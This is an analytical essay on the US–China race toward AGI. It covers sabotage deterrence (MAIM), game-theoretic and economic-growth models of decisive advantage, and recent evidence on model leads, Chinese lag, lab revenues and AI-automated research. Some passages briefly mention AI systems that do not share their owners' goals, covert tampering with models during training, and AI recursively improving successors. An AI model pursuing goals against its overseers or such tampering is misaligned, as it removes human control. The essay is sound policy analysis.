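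Sabotage may also only delay the project. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear programme. If domination would last fifty years, a saboteur that delays it by one year avoids one fiftieth of the harm. The benefit is much greater if the saboteur can use the year to catch up, and Delaney thinks China might. A state with no prospect of catching up would have to keep sabotaging indefinitely, against a victim that had learned from each attack.

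Critics also complain that Hendrycks and colleagues, in arguing for MAIM, claim more about domination than they show. They compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs. Mazarr objects that they don't explain precisely how such an advantage would upset the balance of power. Delaney lists the difficulty of disarming a nuclear state among the reasons for doubt, and Fearon also stresses this difficulty.

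MAIM's defenders need only show that a rival believes in the danger, but it isn't clear that China does. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual. Anyone who wants MAIM to work would therefore have to make China more afraid, which Delaney lists among the policies that supporters might pursue.

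Even a frightened state might not think it will inevitably be dominated. The United States could try to bind itself, for example by training its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same restriction. Delaney doubts that it would accept such strict limits. He also distinguishes being able to defeat any rival from being able to do so with negligible losses. A state that could defeat China might still prefer to trade with it, especially if a few Chinese warheads could survive an attack.

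The comparison with nuclear deterrence is the weakest part of the proposal. During the Cold War, each side was safe because the other gained nothing by striking first, whereas under MAIM each side's safety depends on its readiness to strike first. Mazarr argues that governments would watch each other with near paranoia, and that a state that finished before its rival noticed could block any attack. Both would then have reason to move early. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that hacking a data centre isn't comparable to launching missiles, but that applies only to the lower steps of their escalation ladder.

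To judge whether MAIM would be desirable, Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war, a negotiated slowdown and an American victory without interference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe future under American dominance is worth 1, a safe shared future 0.8, and a nuclear war or an uncontrolled AI 0. If a slowdown raises the chance of keeping AI under control from 50 to 80 percent, the slowdown is worth 0.64, compared with 0.50 for an unhindered race. MAIM would then be preferable as long as its chance of causing a nuclear war was below about 22 percent. If the race already had a 70 percent chance of ending safely, it would be worth 0.70, and MAIM would be worse even with no risk of nuclear war.

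### A game in which both sides sabotage

Root's (2026) paper for RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. The two economies grow most if both countries cooperate, but sabotage is the dominant strategy, so each sabotages the other.

Suppose each country gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 5 and its victim gets 1. These invented numbers follow the order of outcomes in a prisoner's dilemma.

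In MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to make sabotage unnecessary, but in Root's first game both countries carry it out. The game can't represent a threat because both players choose once and at the same time, so neither can wait to see what the other does. The game fits a world of constant covert hacking better than a standoff in which each side holds back until the other makes a bid for dominance.

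Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might produce. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. This is surprising for repeated play, since the chance to retaliate usually helps cooperation. With the invented payoffs, and retaliation that lasts for the rest of the game, cooperation can survive if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. If a wonder weapon raised the lone saboteur's payoff to 10, that chance would have to be at least three in four. A weapon that permanently disabled the victim would prevent any retaliation.

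Cooperation becomes possible in the last version of Root's game, which includes growing risks from misuse, from AI systems that don't share their owners' goals, and from the spread of dangerous capabilities. Suppose sabotage by either country exposes both to a danger that lowers each one's payoff by 2. A lone saboteur then gets 3, less than the 4 it would get by cooperating, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Root suggests that the two countries might cooperate in this situation to keep dangerous AI from spreading. This aim is narrower than a pause, and both could pursue it while still competing.

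### The danger of being confident

In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, warns that a state that becomes sure it is losing may consider extreme responses, including nuclear ones, whether or not it is right. For instance, it could explode a nuclear weapon high above the sea near its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse would destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone. The attacker might gamble that its rival would reply in the same way instead of destroying cities. That gamble seems a poor one, because the pulse would also cut off power to hospitals and water systems.

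Drexler concludes that one side's confidence in winning is dangerous because it makes the other side confident of losing. At present neither side can be sure, because nobody knows which methods will work, what a rival has stolen or how new weapons would perform in battle. He wants governments to treat this uncertainty as a reason to cooperate, first by finding ways to check each other's weapons without exposing their secrets and later by building more defensive weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly warns that the assumptions behind a race make a great-power war more likely.

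This seems to contradict Sarah Kreps, who fears the uncertain period more than its end. Both views can be right, depending on how likely a state already thinks domination is. Suppose a state will sabotage its rival if it thinks the chance of domination is above one third. A state that puts the chance at 20 percent waits, but if it then learned the truth, it would find one time in five that domination was coming, and attack. A state that puts the chance at 50 percent attacks while still uncertain, and learning the truth would stop it half the time.

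Some evidence suggests that such beliefs affect what officials recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first advocated a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This doesn't show that the belief caused the recommendation, since people who favour bold action may also be quicker to believe in a decisive advantage. The participants also knew that nobody would retaliate.

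### Making an attack less tempting

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sorts the ways to prevent an attack on an AGI project into three kinds. A state can protect its project, which lowers s, the chance that sabotage succeeds. It can threaten to retaliate, which raises K, the cost of sabotage. Or it can reassure its rival by sharing technology or being open about its plans, which lowers H or b. Threats are hard to apply to covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. If a state chooses protection, a rival may decide to attack before the protections are finished.

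Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines protection with reassurance. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it never fell far behind, and above all make its data centres and the rest of society harder to disrupt. The promise would do little by itself because, as Fearon explained in 1995, a state that came to expect defeat would have a strong incentive to break it. Mazarr acknowledges that promises alone wouldn't remove the fear, so his proposal rests mainly on resilience and on his expectation that progress will be gradual.

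Mueller developed a related plan, "AGI Rideout", with David Frelinger, a researcher at RAND. They advise the United States to protect its AI industry and to prepare defenses against new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. They present the plan as a way to avoid disaster however fast AI advances, rather than to win the race or slow it. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast episode from September, they compare the race to shooting unmapped rapids, where the crew can steer a little but can't stop the river, and must above all keep the boat upright.

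The word "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, where it meant absorbing an attack without having to respond at once. In the 1950s, each superpower feared that a surprise attack would disarm it. By the late 1960s, both had forces that could survive one, so leaders in a crisis could wait before responding. Frelinger says having time helps a government when it is uncertain and afraid.

The nuclear example worked because both sides could ride out an attack. Frelinger and Mueller write for the United States, which most people think is ahead, but in the theory of preventive war the danger comes from the state that expects to fall behind. Better protected American data centers wouldn't make China feel safer, and might persuade it that it was losing its last means of stopping an American victory. China would need its own defenses against AI-enabled weapons before it could safely wait. Rideout also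 assumes that a state that comes second can survive, so it offers little to people who expect that the winner could defeat any defense.

### Six answers when the loser can act

MAIM assumes that the winner could threaten its rivals' survival. It has little to do with commercial competition, since no government would bomb a data centre to protect a company's sales. But the same data centres often serve ordinary customers too, so attacking one to remove a military threat could also damage a large part of the economy.

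A leader can use its lead to stop a rival, and the rival can sabotage the leader, but the two may not stay evenly matched. If AI makes hacking more effective, the leader will have the best hackers and the best defenses, and might disable its rival's projects with little fear of retaliation. Mutual deterrence would then end before anyone had built superintelligence.

Useful products developed on the way to AGI make a bargain easier because, as in the knowledge pact, they give the leading state something to share. But they also give every country a reason to build more data centres, which makes a bid for dominance harder to identify.

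The risk of an accident gives a state a reason to sabotage even a rival it trusts not to conquer anyone. But sabotage could also cause accidents. Hackers who secretly altered a model during training might make it behave in ways nobody had tested. In a tense period, a government might mistake an ordinary technical failure for an attack.

MAIM can work only if the players know a good deal about each other's projects. Delaney suggests that MAIM's supporters might choose not to give AI projects the strictest computer security, so that rivals could watch them and wouldn't have to use missiles. But weaker security would also help the thieves and terrorists whom Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep away from powerful AI.

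An agreement could replace the threat of sabotage if each side could check that the other was keeping it. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state that mainly wants to finish first is deterred only if it also expects to be caught. Each government therefore needs enough oversight of its own AI companies to prove that it is complying. Once AGI seems close, inspections deter less cheating because little time remains to punish it. RAND recommends preparing penalties and rewards that would apply after AGI arrives, though a state might by then be strong enough to ignore them.

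## Compounding economic growth: dominance without a finishing line

A government can sabotage a rival's bid for dominance only if it recognises the bid. But even gradual progress could produce a decisive winner, because a country might pull ahead by growing faster than the others for long enough, without an attack or a final breakthrough.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the leading project's head start with the length of the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the transition takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second begins. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. If it takes months or years, either outcome is possible. For example, a four-month lead is longer than a three-month transition but only about 3 percent of a ten-year one.

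Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a slow transition is not necessarily safe from domination, because gradual progress can also be very fast. He was disagreeing with people who expect AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with trade and theft spreading growth among many projects and coalitions forming against any frontrunner. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. It reports an older forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20 percent of human jobs to doing all of them.

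### What a lag is worth

If the follower reaches each level of capability a fixed time after the leader, the leader's capability is

2^(lag/doubling time)

times the follower's. This gives the following ratios:

| Lag | Capability doubles yearly | Every four months | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

If the doubling time falls from a year to a month while the lag stays at four months, the ratio rises from 1.26 to 16. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the lag. With monthly doubling, cutting the lag from four months to two reduces the ratio from 16 to 4.

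The formula assumes that both developers follow the same path at the same pace, and that one number can measure capability. It also doesn't measure power. Suppose half the time needed to produce a new weapon goes into design, which AI speeds up, and half into building and testing, which it doesn't. A country whose AI designs 16 times faster than its rival's still needs 53 percent of the rival's time, so it is only 1.9 times as fast overall. Delays in adoption can cancel a lead. According to The Cipher Brief, the American military can take more than a year to certify a vendor and its model, so soldiers might never benefit from a four-month lead in the laboratory. In other fields, a small advantage could matter more than the ratio suggests, for instance if only the leader's AI could find the one flaw that gives access to a rival's network.

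### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Kokotajlo argued that even a slow transition could give one project a decisive advantage. For much of history, a thirty-year lead was probably not enough for one power to defeat all the others, but after the Industrial Revolution it plausibly was. If AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of roughly four months to three years would contain as much progress as thirty years did before. Leads of that length are fairly common today.

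In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he later withdrew a key step because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose each project gains 100 useful ideas a year, so that a three-year lead is 300 secret ideas. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the leader needs 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead, as many as a thirty-year lead required before. But it still has only about 300, which its rivals can now match in under four months.

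Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The lead in ideas grows slightly, but the lead in time shrinks a great deal.

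The fixed lag in the formula above therefore applies to rivals that speed up through their own secret work. If the leader depends mostly on public research, the lag between it and its rivals will shrink as the whole field accelerates. Kokotajlo still guesses that a company with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years could gain a decisive advantage. There is little evidence for this guess, but it implies that the leader's share of new research matters more than how many months ahead it is today.

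### Bigger economies that grow faster

Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether a country could dominate through economic growth alone. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays larger by the same ratio. But after AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to spend. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with

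Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback.

Suppose one economy starts at 2 and another at 1, with k = 0.01 per year. After 25 years the larger is 3 times the size of the smaller, after 40 years 6 times, and after 49 years 51 times. At 50 years the formula gives the larger economy an infinite size, so it can apply only until physical limits slow growth. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

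Aschenbrenner makes a similar claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. He thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year and put the leaders' economies far ahead within a decade. If one country grows at 30 percent a year and its rival at 3 percent, the leader's economy does grow tenfold relative to its rival's in ten years. But if the rival also reaches 30 percent two years later, the leader's relative gain is only a factor of 1.6. Aschenbrenner's conclusion therefore requires either that something keeps the rival from starting its own rapid growth or that the growth rate keeps rising.

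Trade weakens Davidson's argument too, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded among themselves and had the same technology, they would outgrow it. A country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

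No country can make everything it needs, least of all advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. If output later doubled at least once a year, a country determined to dominate might accept this loss, or threaten to accept it to get better terms of trade.

### A lead that feeds itself

Davidson's equation treats an economy as a single quantity. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) separates the economy into its parts and asks when a temporary lead becomes self-reinforcing. He defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that keeps widening, so that the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter.

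The model tracks four gaps between two blocs of countries. The quality gap x measures whose AI is better, and the deployment gap z measures who uses AI more widely. The hardware gap h covers chips, data centres and energy, and the fourth gap covers ordinary capital such as factories. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the blocs, so 0.7 means a twofold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold one.

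Better AI is easier to deploy, and wide deployment teaches developers how to improve it. Working against this, followers imitate the leader's technology and eventually adopt it. Once the initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the yearly changes are

change in x = βz − ax

change in z = ρx − bz.

Here β is how much deployment improves quality, and ρ is how much quality increases deployment. The rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves are a and b. If both are positive, a lead becomes self-reinforcing when

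βρ > ab.

Suppose a and b are both 0.2, so that either gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01, less than the 0.04 needed for the lead to grow, and a twofold lead in income shrinks to 1.4-fold in seven years. If β and ρ are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09, and the same lead grows to fourfold in seven years and sixteenfold in fourteen, even if the leader's AI doesn't improve itself.

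A shortage of chips or electricity limits how far the leader can extend its deployment, but it can also become a barrier for the follower. The leader earns more, builds more data centres and learns more from using them. Let g be how strongly an income gap adds to the hardware gap, and c the rate at which the hardware gap would close by itself. If capital adjusts quickly, a lead limited by hardware becomes self-reinforcing when

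βg > a(c − g).

With a and c at 0.2, β must be above 0.6 if g is 0.05, but only above 0.2 if g is 0.1. So a country that invests its gains heavily in hardware needs much less learning from deployment to keep pulling ahead.

Ordinary capital affects the timing of divergence. A bloc with twice its rival's AI quality and the same deployment immediately has about 1.6 times its rival's income, and this ratio grows to 2 as factories and machines catch up with the new technology. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays divergence but cannot prevent it.

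### What the simulations show

Nobody knows the values of these quantities for AGI, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values chosen at random from wide ranges. The leader began with an advantage that lasted from 3 to 24 months and then faded. After twenty years, with capital that adjusts quickly, the outcomes were:

| Head start | Lead dies away | Lead grows, but stays below hundredfold | Income lead of a hundredfold or more |
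|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A hundredfold lead after twenty years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. With slow capital, the leader reached that lead in 39 to 58 percent of the simulations.

These percentages describe the chosen ranges and are not probabilities. The most important range is for a, the rate at which the quality gap closes by itself. It runs from 0.3, at which the gap halves in a little over two years, to −0.5, at which the gap doubles in less than a year and a half. Negative values, which represent an intelligence explosion, make up about 62 percent of the range. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold lead, 1,942 had a negative value of a.

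About 1,500 simulations must have had a positive value of a, and only 82 of them, roughly 5 percent, reached a hundredfold lead. When a was negative, nearly 80 percent did. If quality gaps tend to close, extreme dominance should therefore be rare in this model, even though the headline results make it look common. In the simulations where the lead grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's after twenty years.

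The lower limit of −0.5 comes from a short calculation. Software progress currently doubles the effective computing power of AI about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for quality, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after rivals imitate it. Multiplying the extra growth, 3 × 1.4, by a half and a quarter gives about 0.5. If only a twentieth remained, the result would be 0.1.

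The model's use of this number is also a problem. The calculation gives the speed at which a leader with automated research would pull away, but the model multiplies 0.5 by the size of the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader is about 2.7 times as good, so the model probably makes small leads grow too slowly and large ones too quickly.

Sytsma also tests what happens if the follower intervenes once the leader's income is five times its own. In a strategy he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's computing power, supplies and construction. At medium strength, this prevents a hundredfold lead in 67.5 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6.2 percent of cases with one. Acting earlier usually works better. Governments normally impose such restrictions on countries that are behind them, however, and a follower with a fifth of the leader's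 income could impose them only if it controlled something the leader needed, such as a stage in making chips.

Several of the model's simplifications make extreme outcomes more likely. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, that nobody loses control of it, and that no alliance forms against the leader. He also keeps the strength of each feedback fixed, however large the gap becomes. If imitation grew stronger as the gap widened, he notes, the lead would eventually stop growing, though it might still be very large. He presents the report as an analysis of how leads can grow, not as a forecast.

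### Copying, theft and factories abroad

Davidson finds imitation the most convincing objection to his own argument. A leader has to discover each technology, while a follower can buy a product and take it apart, hire people who know how it works, or train its own model on the answers of the leader's model. Followers can also learn from announcements. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computing power at the time of use, and Davidson thinks the graph made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training methods for its R1 model.

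In the RAND model, copying helps the follower most when it happens repeatedly. In the example where β and ρ are 0.3 and the gaps in quality and deployment are equal, the income lead grows from twofold to fourfold in seven years. If the follower steals or downloads the leader's best model, the quality gap disappears at once, but the leader still uses AI more widely and continues to learn from it. The income lead shrinks, then takes about seven years to return to its old size. A follower that obtained the leader's best model every seven years would therefore never fall further behind, even though the lead is self-reinforcing.

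DeepSeek's success could therefore mean that the race tends toward balance, or only that one route to dominance was temporarily blocked. RAND's newsletter post, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, raises this question. One successful imitation can't settle it, because a follower might catch up in model quality and still fall behind in data centres and in how widely its models are used.

Secrecy may also become easier. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks will become much rarer once AI systems do the research, because no human employee will know the important secrets and no human spy can join the team. Followers would then lose a major way of imitating the leader just as its research was accelerating, though they could still learn from the products it sold.

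Those sales might be hard to prevent. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by working with them. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories. If several AI companies compete for the contract, the German firm may keep most of the profit, and the next generation of robots will be in Germany too. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that made its own companies rich. Davidson therefore thinks a leader could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely form of that effort is an alliance that tightens controls on chip exports.

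### Inventing a technology or spreading it

CNAS examines how AGI could strengthen or weaken the United States and China, and argues that building it would not automatically make a state dominant. The German factory example suggests one way a leader in AI might gain little, since its AI might mainly enrich the countries that used it.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and machine tools changed the balance of power slowly, as they spread through many industries. The countries that adopted them widely gained most, even when other countries had invented them or led in the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy partly because it had enough ordinary mechanical engineers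 to use machine tools in many kinds of factory.

*National Power After AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares a widely used innovation to a change in the environment that helps states whose resources and institutions happen to suit it. Railways, for instance, favoured countries that had the materials for steel. A state could therefore lead in AI research and still gain less than a rival better prepared to use the results.

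China's policy fits Ding's argument fairly well. Panelists at a discussion described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that China puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries, under its "AI Plus" strategy, while American firms often emphasise breakthroughs. Rosenwasser's article for The Cipher Brief reports that China accounts for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots and builds more new electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. These figures show that China can build and install machinery on a large scale, but they don't measure how well its firms use AI.

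This matters for the RAND results because the simulated leader starts level or ahead in quality, deployment and hardware. If the United States instead had a 35 percent lead in quality and China an equal lead in deployment, incomes in the example with β and ρ at 0.3 would start equal and both gaps would close, even though a general lead would have been self-reinforcing. If China's lead in deployment were larger than the American lead in quality, China would pull ahead.

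Ding's cases may still be a poor guide to AGI. Electricity could not design the factories that used it or train their workers, whereas AGI could do much of both, so adoption might take years instead of decades. Building factories and power lines, getting permits and persuading managers to change how they work would still take time. His argument is therefore strong evidence about AI that depends on skilled people, but weaker evidence about AGI.

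### The six questions when nobody makes a strategic choice

The leader gets a growing share of world output, and the follower can become richer even as its share falls toward zero. A leader with a hundred times the follower's income could spend 1 percent of its own income on weapons and match the follower's entire income. But as North Korea shows, a poor country with nuclear weapons can still be dangerous to invade. Economic dominance might also be temporary, because followers could catch up once technology reached its limits. Davidson suggests that a leader could make its dominance permanent by claiming most of the solar system's energy and materials before others do. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so far more is available in space.

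In these models, a leader cannot attack its rival and doesn't need to. Davidson sets military intervention aside, and Sytsma says that an economic advantage does not imply the ability to coerce others. In reality, a country that expected to become irrelevant would have years to consider a preventive attack. In RAND's simulations, the leader takes about ten years on average to gain a hundredfold lead when an intelligence explosion occurs. Growing would break no international rule, which might make an attack harder to justify, but the follower would be no less afraid.

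Intermediate steps earn income, which makes a lead grow. A country that pauses in a self-reinforcing race therefore gives up future growth as well as current sales. If leads tend to close, the same pause costs much less, because the country can expect to catch up afterwards.

These models leave out accidents. RAND's model assumes that AI works as its owners intend, so faster deployment is always better for the country doing it. A serious accident might hurt the leader most, because more of its economy would depend on AI, or it might harm everyone. Either possibility would give the leader a reason to slow down.

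The model's blocs don't observe each other or choose how fast to go. Real governments would need to know whether leads were growing or closing. In the two examples above, a twofold income lead becomes 1.9-fold or 2.2-fold after a year, and errors in measuring the quality and use of AI could easily hide the difference. Sytsma recommends tracking how fast deployment spreads, how much income goes into hardware and how much developers learn from use, instead of watching only for new capabilities.

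The models contain no agreements either, but growth would make some agreements cheap. A leader with a hundred times the follower's income could double the follower's income by giving away 1 percent of its own. The follower would have to trust the leader to keep paying, since by then it could do little about a broken promise. Davidson describes a similar problem within a coalition. If countries with 51 percent of world output outgrew the rest, a slightly smaller majority among them could later outgrow its partners in the same way. Countries that foresaw this might refuse to join unless they shared an ideology or could bind themselves not to split again.

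## The competition since 2023: short leads, several winners and some pauses

More than three years of evidence can now help answer whether leads in AI tend to grow or close. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, researchers have scored about two hundred models on a common scale, OpenAI and Anthropic have each built up annual revenues in the tens of billions of dollars, and both have at times stopped some of their work for safety reasons. Nobody has reached AGI, so this evidence can't settle how the race ends, but it shows how the competitors behave before then.

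### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, a little over three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (The Decoder) reports that the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took it from GPT-4, and the summer of 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

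The count is of models, so it rises even when a company replaces its own best model. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 times that the lead passed from one laboratory to another. Some changes are also too small to mean much. ProPakistani reported that in June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In a table from May, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro a confidence interval of 156 to 167, so the two models may well have been equally good.

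Two companies that improve at the same pace and release models in alternate months will swap first place every month, though neither gains on the other. The frequent changes of leader are therefore good evidence that the leaders are close together, but weaker evidence that a company with a real lead would soon lose it. The leaders were still releasing models at short intervals in November 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second on its index. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, was an example of gradual progress, only slightly better than the model before it and about 17 percent cheaper per task.

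### How far behind is China?

Most of the strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, come from Chinese companies. Researchers therefore use the lag of open models behind closed ones to estimate China's lag, but the estimate is rough because Alibaba, for one, keeps some of its models closed.

The usual way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to take an open model's score and find how long ago a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies the method to Artificial Analysis scores. The UK's AI Security Institute has separately estimated the lag for Chinese open models on cyber tasks.

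| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks, Chinese open models | 4 to 7 months |

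A lag of this kind measures how long ago the leaders reached the followers' current level. In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. GLM's makers may need more or less than 3.4 months to get from 51 to 60. Similarly, Epoch AI equates its four-month lag with a gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. If Chinese companies improve at the same pace, they will need about eight months to reach today's American level.

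Public tests may also make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch's estimate of four months would become nearly eight if adjusted by that factor. The paper also notes that the private results may be too low for Chinese models, because testers often run them through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting lowers a model's score.

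At the other extreme, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index describes the performance gap between the two countries as "effectively closed". Stanford measures the gap in benchmark percentages instead of months, and two countries can score within a few points of each other on a test that has become easy for both. Epoch's index is designed to keep distinguishing between models after they have mastered individual tests, so its estimate of a gap of several months is more convincing.

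The lag is much longer in hardware. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, says China is "probably many years behind" in making advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He has an incentive to say so, because his government restricts chip sales to China and wants the policy to look successful. Still, a country whose models are months behind could easily be years behind in the hardware that trains and runs them.

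### Two companies growing at once

In a winner-take-all market, one company's success should leave its rivals with little. Anthropic's revenue was only $41 million in 2023 (Mint, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*). In 2026 it was $4.73 billion in the first quarter and about $11.6 billion in the second (Cyprus Mail, *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO*, 2026), then $16.96 billion in the third (CIOL, *Anthropic Eyes $1.4 Trillion IPO, but Can AI Growth Justify the Cost?*, 2026). These figures are the most reliable in the industry because they come from the documents that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

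OpenAI has filed nothing comparable. Sherwood News, citing OpenAI's finance chief, reported that the company's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios cited unnamed sources for an unconfirmed annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. A mid-August report had given a figure of over $40 billion. Growth of 75 percent in under seven weeks is hard to believe, so the two reports probably used different dates or definitions.

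Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, comes to about $68 billion a year. If OpenAI's true figure is $70 billion, Anthropic is the runner-up and earns 97 percent as much. If it is $40 billion, OpenAI is the runner-up and earns 59 percent as much. Either way, the runner-up earns a great deal, and both companies have grown several times over at the same time.

Revenue from the steps toward AGI nearly covers their cost, despite the enormous losses in the headlines. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Most of that loss arose because Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. Its operating loss over nine months was about $1.26 billion, or 4 percent of revenue.

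But Anthropic is spending as if later steps will pay far more. Mint puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing power, at $900.9 billion, or about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Investors who accept a valuation of around $1.4 trillion are making a similar bet. Today's revenues show that a runner-up can do well before the race ends, but not whether the finish is worth more than everything before it.

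Some of Anthropic's competitors may be catching up by paying to use Claude and training their own models on its answers. In its prospectus, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint thinks these are likely to include such laboratories. On nine months' revenue of $33 billion, that would be roughly $2 billion from rule-breakers of all kinds.

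### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A lead of a few months becomes more dangerous if the leader's AI can speed up the leader's research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic's main business plan is to speed up its research this way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he reads the prospectus as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop", meaning that its models improve their own successors.

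Anthropic publishes its own measure of progress toward this. In September 2026 it announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders can't easily check the figure. According to the prospectus, Claude also wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

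Writing code is only one part of research. If a company automated 26 percent of its research so that this part took no time, and the rest took as long as before, its research would go about 1.35 times as fast. People would still have to choose experiments and wait for computers to run them. If an engineer produces 45 times as much code, much of it may also be code that nobody would have thought worth writing by hand.

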